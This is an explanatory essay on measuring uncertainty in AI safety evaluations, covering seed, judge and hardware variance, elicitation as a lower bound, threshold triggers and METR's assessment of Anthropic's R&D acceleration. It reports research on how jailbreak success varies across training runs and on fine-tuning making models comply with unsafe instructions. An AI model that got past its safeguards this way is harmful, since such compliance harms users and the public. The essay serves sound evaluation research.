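D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. The standard deviation of accuracy across the classifiers was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary images and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary images hardly helped to predict its accuracy on distorted ones.

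*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in language models. It compared ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was mostly consistent between seeds, but the models agreed only moderately on individual questions (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two of the ten 410-million-parameter models were outliers whose training had become unstable. A random five of those ten runs would have a 22% chance of including neither outlier. The five-run interval above assumes that rates follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution across runs, and five runs are too few to check this.

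In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a baseline model's average score was between 54.0 and 54.5 across three seeds. The new training method raised that average every time, but its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. With only one seed, the researchers could have reported either a small loss or a small gain on that test.

Safety measurements tend to concern details of this kind. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on harmless data, with five seeds per setting, and tested them on 440 unsafe instructions. Every setting made the models more harmful. In the most extreme case, though, a model carried out 73% or 82% of the instructions depending on the seed. Randomness in the answers may account for some of that gap.

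*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each stage of training contributed to differences in how often prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards succeeded. The researchers pretrained models with three seeds on each of 25 datasets, then gave every model the same safety training with two seeds, which produced 150 models with a billion parameters each. The choice of pretraining data explained 49% of the variance in the success rate, the pretraining run 32% and the safety-training seed 19%. These shares are imprecise (the interval for data is 12% to 70%), but about half of the variance came from randomness that a developer doesn't control.

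The pretraining run mattered even more for which prompts succeeded. Success rates per prompt correlated at 0.98 between two models from the same pretraining run, 0.81 between models from different runs on the same data, and 0.78 between models trained on different data. A list of prompts that one model resists is therefore weaker evidence about a retrained model than the overall success rate might suggest.

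The variation is sometimes small. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated reinforcement learning with three seeds and found standard deviations of about 0.5 points or less for models with 32 billion parameters, compared with 0.7 to 1.0 for those with 7 billion. According to the formula, one run per method is enough to detect a 2-point gain when *σ* is 0.5 points, but it takes several runs to find out that *σ* is so small. But *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between three training runs was roughly twice the error bar usually quoted, and *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found large differences between eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even with the data in a fixed order. All of these models are much smaller than the leading systems, which few developers could afford to train five times.

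To save compute, *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests checking how much a benchmark score fluctuates between the last few saved versions of a single run. Across benchmarks, this fluctuation correlated strongly with the variation from random starting weights (*R*² of 0.82) and from data order (0.86), so it can help a developer identify noisy benchmarks. But a strong correlation doesn't make the two quantities equal, and *What Broke & Why* rejects using such fluctuations to decide how many seeds to run.

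A developer with only one run can still say what its uncertainty interval leaves out. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark of harmful side effects from fine-tuning, covers 104 combinations of model and data with one run each. The paper states that its intervals don't include the full variability between runs.

### Prompts, judges and hardware

The arithmetic of the five runs applies to anything the evaluator chooses only once or a few times. If a score averages *N* items, *V* prompt wordings and *M* judges, its variance is roughly

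*σ*²(items)/*N* + *σ*²(prompts)/*V* + *σ*²(judges)/*M* + interaction terms

Adding items shrinks only the first term and some of the interactions. Messing (2026) shows in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that ordinary intervals therefore have worse coverage as *N* grows, because they narrow around a score that still depends on one prompt and one judge.

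In Messing's safety example, three AI judges rated 141 answers from four AIs. Differences between the judges, including disagreements on particular items and prompts, made up 73% of the variance, and prompt wording alone less than 0.5%. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would roughly halve the standard error at nine times the cost. Messing's intervals are meant to generalise to other judges, so they are too wide for an evaluator who cares about only one fixed panel. Averaging over more judges doesn't remove a bias they all share.

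Hardware can change the answers of a model with fixed weights. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the total depends slightly on the order of addition, which varies with the number and type of chips. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models at temperature zero on 12 hardware set-ups. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 points on a 30-question mathematics contest, about the same as if a coin toss had decided whether each answer was right. On a set of 500 questions, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. With 32-bit numbers, the variation almost disappeared.

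In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on similar contests and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The highest figures are probably ranges rather than standard deviations, because independent attempts at 30 questions can't have a standard deviation above about 9 points. Even so, several published improvements to one small model were within the variation of the original model's scores.

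An AI agent's score also varies between runs and with the computer the agent works on. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at software tasks and found that the score from a single run through the benchmark could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the same model scored 6 points higher on a set of command-line tasks with no memory and processor limits than with strict ones. Modest extra resources mainly prevented crashes, but generous ones let the agent solve tasks in ways that were impossible under tighter limits. Part of the 6-point difference is therefore a difference in the estimand, the quantity being measured, and averaging over set-ups would combine answers to two different questions.

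### Laplace approximations and ensembles

A Laplace approximation extends the local method to a network's predictions. It treats the posterior as a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, and computes the covariance by adding a term for the prior to the Hessian and inverting the sum. Software then draws weights from this Gaussian and records how much the predictions vary.

In the two-weight network, the Hessian at *w* = 2 and *v* = 3 implies that adding 2 to *w* and subtracting 3 from *v* doesn't change the loss. But this leads to *w* = 4 and *v* = 0, where the output is always zero instead of 6*x*. The good weights lie on a curve, and the approximation replaces it with a straight line. Calculating the Hessian more accurately doesn't fix this because, as Lau and colleagues point out, the loss of a neural network isn't quadratic near its minima. The full Hessian for a billion weights would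 also have 10¹⁸ entries, so software has to simplify it or treat only a few layers as uncertain.

A Laplace approximation can still help flag inputs whose predictions change when the weights change slightly, if the evaluator confirms on held-out data that those predictions are less reliable. It can't support a claim about the training method, because it covers only weights near one solution, and another training run may reach a different one.

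An ensemble, meaning several networks trained separately, does sample other solutions. D'Amour and colleagues found that pairs of their classifiers disagreed on 16% of ordinary images and 51% of images of objects in unusual settings. If the members come from full, independent training runs, they support the same kind of interval as the five runs above. Agreement between them doesn't show that they are right, because they share data and design and can make the same mistakes.

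Many ensembles take less compute than this because their members all start from one pretrained model. Chang and colleagues' correlations of 0.98 and 0.81 suggest that such an ensemble would greatly understate how much models vary in which prompts get past their safeguards. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned each of five pretrained language models 20 times. For a claim about the whole training process, the resulting 100 models count as five clusters of 20 rather than 100 independent samples.

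### The best score found is a lower bound

Even with fixed weights, what a model can do depends on how people use it. Elicitation is the process of trying to bring out a model's full ability with better prompts, tools, scaffolds and sometimes further fine-tuning. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* presents it as a way to avoid underestimating models. Mathematically, elicitation is an optimisation over set-ups. If *s*(*c*) is the model's true success rate with set-up *c*, the attainable capability is the highest *s*(*c*) over all the set-ups that a user or attacker could build. Evaluators try only some of these, so the highest *s*(*c*) among those they try is a lower bound on the attainable capability.

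A model's score can differ between scaffolds by far more than the sampling error. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold for the same model reached 62.2%. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so the Wilson interval around the first score is 29% to 37%. That interval is correct for the simple scaffold, but it doesn't account for how much a better scaffold could raise the score.

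As with any search from a limited set of starting points, the result depends on where the evaluator began and how long they continued, and it also depends on compute. The AI Security Institute describes an agent's capability as a curve of score against compute budget, and treats a score as a lower bound if the curve is still rising when the test stops. In its hacking tests, each doubling of the tokens per attempt raised the success rate by about the same amount. If a doubling adds 5 percentage points, going from 1 million to 50 million tokens adds about 28.

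The token budget also affects estimates of progress. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, time horizons doubled every 40 to 50 days when each AI had 50 million tokens, but every 67 to 91 days with a smaller budget. An interval computed by resampling tasks at one budget can't account for this difference.

Random error complicates the lower bound, because the highest observed score may exceed the true rate of every set-up. Suppose an evaluator tests 20 prompts, each on its own random sample of 100 tasks, and every prompt has a true success rate of 50%. The best observed score will be about 59% on average. The evaluator should therefore retest the best prompt on fresh tasks. If it passes 60 of 100, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound is 52%, and the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the attainable rate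 is at least that high.

No similar calculation gives an upper bound. A curve that levels off is some evidence that one scaffold has reached its limit, but a different scaffold might go further. The AI Security Institute also cautions that the plateaus in its hacking tests could shift with more attempts. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that safeguards have to allow for more capability than the tests demonstrated, without certainty about how much more.

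## What to report when a safety threshold is at stake

Some AI developers promise to take extra precautions once a measured quantity passes a set value. If the estimate is close to that value, the decision can depend on which end of the interval the developer looks at, how the evaluator rounded the estimate and which data went into it. All of this mattered in autumn 2026, when Anthropic had to decide whether AI had doubled the pace of its own progress.

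### Anthropic's threshold of a doubled pace

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) summarises its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. First, the company must observe or expect overall capabilities improving at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. Second, the automation of research by AI must be a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that, by that point, the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

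In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it didn't yet believe its research was moving twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) noted that the company had become less confident of this, because its task-based tests had begun to saturate. Anthropic then gave METR eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff, which led to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

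| Quantity | Estimate | Range | Kind of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of a benchmark index since October 2025, relative to before | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 | 95% confidence interval |
| The same growth under other analysis choices | varies | 1.1 to 2.9 | Spread of the estimates |
| Overall acceleration on well-specified tasks | about 2 times | roughly 1.3 to 3 | Judgement |

### How METR formed the range

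The benchmark index is Anthropic's version of the ECI, and the 1.9 is a ratio of two growth rates. For example, the ratio would be 1.9 if an index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards. If the true earlier rate were 12, the ratio would be about 1.6, and if it were 8, about 2.4. Equal errors in the earlier rate move the ratio further up than down, which may be why the interval extends further above 1.9 than below it.

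The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. It leaves out several choices that also affect the ratio:

- The break date. An evaluator who picks October 2025 because the line bends there has searched for a bend, and an interval that treats the date as given ignores the search. Ho and colleagues' detection method often raised false alarms for a similar reason.
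- The models in the fit. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) passes on METR's explanation that its own figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. With all developers' models in the fit, the estimate falls to 1.4.
- The assumed distribution of task difficulty. Other assumptions give 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. These are only the best estimates under each assumption. Each would have an interval of its own, so the full uncertainty is wider than 1.1 to 2.9.

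Epoch AI handled the break date more openly in its own analysis of whether capabilities have accelerated. It lists seven competing trends, including a straight line, a quadratic and an exponential. Another is a line that may bend once, with the bend included only if it improves the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). The BIC penalty for each extra parameter is half the logarithm of the number of observations, in log-likelihood units. A bend adds two parameters, a date and a new slope, so with 20 models it has to improve the log-likelihood by at least 3.0.

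The overall estimate of about 2 also draws on interviews, surveys and internal measurements. Most, but not all, of METR's team agreed on it. The range of 1.3 to 3 describes values that would not have surprised the team, so it has no statistical coverage. Readers can't repeat the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. McCandlish argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers speed up too.

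### Triggers based on the estimate or a limit

A developer could apply a threshold of 2 to these numbers in at least three ways:

| Take precautions if | Benchmark index | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate is at least 2 | No (1.9) | Yes, if "about 2" counts as 2 |
| The lower limit is at least 2 | No (1.5) | No (1.3) |
| The upper limit is at least 2 | Yes (2.8) | Yes (3) |

If safeguards are triggered only when the interval's lower limit passes the threshold, they may come too late, because this rule requires strong evidence that the AI has already crossed it. Triggering them as soon as the upper limit passes the threshold may impose them before they are needed, since they can be withheld only while there is strong evidence that the AI is still below it. Using the estimate alone ignores the interval, and when the true value is at the threshold, this rule triggers safeguards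 about half the time.

Either limit can be one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while a one-sided 95% limit puts the whole 5% at the end that matters. This reduces the bell-curve multiplier from 1.96 to 1.645 and, for two harmful answers in 50, lowers the upper Wilson limit from 13.5% to 11.4%. A developer that had promised a rate below 12% would fail under the two-sided interval but pass under the one-sided limit, so it has to choose between them before the test.

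The chances of error are easy to calculate if the logarithm of the estimated acceleration follows a bell curve. A standard error of 0.16 on the natural-log scale gives 95% intervals about as wide, in relative terms, as METR's. With one-sided 95% limits, each trigger then leads to precautions this often:

| True acceleration | Estimate at least 2 | Lower limit at least 2 | Upper limit at least 2 |
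|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4% | under 0.1% | 44% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 5% | 95% |
| 2.5 | 92% | 40% | over 99% |
| 3.0 | 99% | 81% | over 99% |

Even if progress had tripled, the lower-limit trigger would miss it about one time in five, or about two times in three if the standard error were twice as large. A developer with a lower-limit trigger can therefore delay safeguards by measuring imprecisely. Under an upper-limit trigger, imprecise measurement brings safeguards in sooner, which gives the developer a reason to pay for a better test. This seems the better incentive for severe risks, although a very noisy test would trigger safeguards almost regardless of actual progress.

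A developer with a posterior probability of having passed the threshold can weigh the risk of adding safeguards too late against the risk of adding them unnecessarily. If adding them late would be nine times as bad, adding them now has the lower expected harm once that probability exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. For the 40 tasks and the 16-hour limit, the developer would add safeguards given the 14% probability from the weak prior, but not given the 0.5% from the fixed steepness.

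### Whether Anthropic passed its threshold

As Cotra summarises it, the policy's definition doesn't specify a confidence level. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, read the findings on 6 November as showing that Anthropic had already passed the threshold. The estimate of about 2 supports this reading. METR also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. The definition requires only a plausible attribution to AI. If it required AI alone to double the pace, AI's contribution would fall short, because 80% of a rise from 1 to 2 gives only 1.8.

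The comparison is inexact because METR and the policy use different baselines. METR compared recent progress with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. METR warned that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. In the example with 10 and 19 points a year, using a fastest sustained rate of 12 as the baseline would lower the ratio from 1.9 to 1.6. METR's figure also covers well-specified tasks, while the policy covers capabilities overall.

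Anthropic's wording changed within days. Early in November, its share prospectus said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two later statements. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". An amended prospectus on 10 November said that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

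Zinner points out that both documents can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. The policy allows for this by counting expected as well as observed progress. But an interval around past growth can't support a claim about future models. To check that claim, a reader would need the forecast, its range and its assumptions.

### Many metrics and many versions

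A 95% limit is wrong up to 5% of the time, and a developer that calculates many of them will get some wrong. Suppose 20 independent metrics each have a lower-limit trigger, and every true value is at its threshold or negligibly below it. Each trigger has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of limits. For 20 metrics, a total error rate of 5% becomes 0.25% per limit, and the multiplier rises from 1.645 to 2.81. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even if the metrics are correlated. But it also makes lower-limit triggers, which are already slow to detect danger, even slower.

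Repeated testing is more worrying when a pass leads to release. Suppose a developer keeps adjusting a chatbot and testing it on new requests until the 95% upper limit on its rate of harmful answers falls below 1%. If the true rate stays at 1%, each version has about a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is 40%. To keep the overall chance at 5%, the developer needs a 99.5% limit for each version. This replaces the 3 in the rule of three with 5.3, so a version needs 528 answers without a harmful one instead of 299.

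A developer doesn't need wider limits if it releases an AI only when all 20 upper limits are below their thresholds. An AI that truly exceeds one threshold has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, so it has at most a 5% chance of passing them all. The extra tests only make it harder for a safe AI to pass. A report should therefore state how many metrics and versions the developer tested, including any it doesn't publish, and how it combines the results into a decision.

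### What system cards and evaluators state

Anthropic's August report shows how a rounded claim can hide how close a result is to a threshold. The public version said that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. It described that estimate as more likely too high than too low, but said that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

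Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, relied partly on a staff survey about what Claude Opus 4.6 could do, and its summary counted one missing response as a negative one. One response can matter in a small survey. If one of ten people says that the AI could automate their work and another doesn't reply, the rate is one in nine among those who answered, but could be two in ten if everyone had. METR (2026) also criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options. It agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on later evidence and judged the evidence in the report inadequate.

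METR handled missing participants better in its own study of how much AI tools speed up software developers. METR (2026) reported that more developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and that their absence probably biased the estimated speed-up downwards. It also disclosed that it had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and that its time measurements were unreliable for developers who ran several AI agents at once. It concluded that the data were only very weak evidence for how much the speed-up had grown. Reporting the likely direction of the bias helps a reader more than a general warning about selection.

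The November assessment of Anthropic also reports missing evidence well, within the limits of METR's access. It lists in a table the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Outsiders can see which conclusions depend on the redacted parts, even though they can't check those parts.

### Labelling error bars

Many published charts have error bars that extend one standard error in each direction. If the estimate is normally distributed, such bars contain the true value only about 68% of the time, but readers tend to treat them as nearly certain to contain it. Arawjo argues in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that developers should default to 95% intervals and always label them.

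Suppose two AIs each answer a different set of 400 questions and score 70% and 75%. The 95% interval for the difference is −1.2 to 11.2 percentage points, which includes zero. One-standard-error bars would make the second AI look clearly better, because they run from 67.7% to 72.3% and from 72.8% to 77.2% and don't overlap. The 95% intervals for the two scores do overlap, which gives a more cautious impression.

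Judging a difference by whether two 95% intervals overlap can also be too cautious, since Arawjo notes that intervals that just touch correspond to a *p*-value of about 0.006. Arawjo also suggests drawing bars that are solid out to the 95% limits and fade towards the 99% and 99.9% limits, because experiments found that people draw more accurate conclusions from bars with gradual edges. Standard errors are still useful in the text or a table, where other researchers can reuse them, but doubling them to get an interval works badly for small or skewed samples, such as the 40 tasks.

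Error bars are often poorly labelled. Arawjo found that Scale AI called its bars only a "range", and that Epoch AI labelled its standard errors in only two views of its data. Anthropic described some bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", without saying whether they were standard errors or intervals. If Anthropic resampled the attempts at each problem but not the problems themselves, the bars describe performance on those problems only. Arawjo found clearly labelled 95% intervals in only one report, METR's page of time horizons, where the bars were almost too faint to see.

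### What scaling-law papers leave out

Fitted metrics need more documentation than averages do, and research papers often fail to provide it. The most detailed count is by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, the survey that Czech and colleagues quote. It covers 51 papers on scaling laws, 45 of which fitted a formula:

| Detail | Papers that provide it, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Training setup | 40 |
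| Definitions of the variables in the formula | 36 |
| How the researchers evaluated the models | 29 |
| How they fitted the curve | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Metric scores or saved models | 17 |

The other 23 papers don't describe the optimisation, so readers can't tell whether a fit stopped early, as the Chinchilla fit did. Many papers also don't report how many data points they used. Among those that do, the number ranges from four to several hundred and is mostly below 50.

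Li and colleagues propose a four-part checklist covering the formula, the training runs, the data taken from those runs and the fitting. The fitting part includes the objective, the algorithm and its settings, the starting values, the data used and how the researchers validated the result. The summary version of the checklist doesn't include an interval, so a safety report needs a few more items.

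### A reporting list

A report on a fitted metric should state the following when a safety decision depends on it:

- The estimand, in the same terms as the threshold. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that AI made their own work 12 times faster, while METR put the company's progress at about twice the old rate. Both numbers describe a speed-up, but only the second is close to what the policy is about.
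- The unit of resampling. When each of the 40 tasks had two identical runs, resampling runs instead of tasks gave the horizon a false upper limit.
- The interval's method, its level, and whether it is one-sided. The same 40 tasks give an upper end of 17 hours by the local method and none by the profile method.
- Starting points and convergence, including how many starts reached the best solution, the slope at the end of the search, and whether the software summed or averaged the loss. Readers need these to tell a precise estimate from a search that barely moved.
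- Rival optima within the cut-off, with the value of the metric at each. One may be on the other side of the threshold.
- Excluded data, with the reason and the likely direction of the bias. This applies to tasks, models, survey answers and failed bootstrap refits. Adding unreleased models raised the estimate for Anthropic from 1.7 to 1.9.
- Alternative models, chosen before seeing the results if possible, with an estimate and an interval from each. An interval from one curve takes that curve for granted.
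- Unrounded estimates of every parameter, with their covariance matrix or posterior draws. A value of 1.97 can become "about 2" or "less than 2", and rounding also spoiled the published Chinchilla formula.
- Code and data, down to the outcome of each attempt. If some data must stay secret, the report should say what the developer withheld and whether the conclusion depends on it, and an outside evaluator should be able to rerun the analysis.

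The decision rule belongs in the report too, with the date the developer adopted it. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the developer chose the rule after seeing which one its AI would pass.

For the AI that passed 16 of 20 one-hour tasks and 11 of 20 four-hour tasks, a paragraph that follows the list could read:

> This test estimates the task length at which the AI, with the scaffold described above, succeeds half the time on tasks like these. The AI attempted 40 tasks once each, all from different families. It passed 16 of 20 one-hour tasks and 11 of 20 four-hour tasks, and the analysis includes every attempt. A logistic curve in log2 hours (*a* = 1.3863, *b* = 0.5928) gives a 50% time horizon of 5.06 hours. The two-sided 95% profile-likelihood interval starts at 2.3 hours and has no upper limit, because a flat curve fits only 1.45 log-likelihood units worse than the best curve, within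 the cut-off of 1.92. The best curve matches both pass rates exactly and the log-likelihood has a single peak, so the estimate doesn't depend on where the fit starts. The interval assumes a logistic curve that doesn't rise with task length, and two task lengths are too few to test that shape. In a bootstrap over tasks, about 6% of resamples had no finite horizon, and counting these as unlimited gives the same interval. The probability that the horizon exceeds 16 hours is 14% under a flat prior on success rates that don't rise with task length, and 0.5% if the steepness is fixed at 0.593. Before the test, the developer committed to adding safeguards unless the interval's upper limit was below 16 hours. The interval has no upper limit, so the safeguards apply. The four counts are the complete data, and the code accompanies this report.
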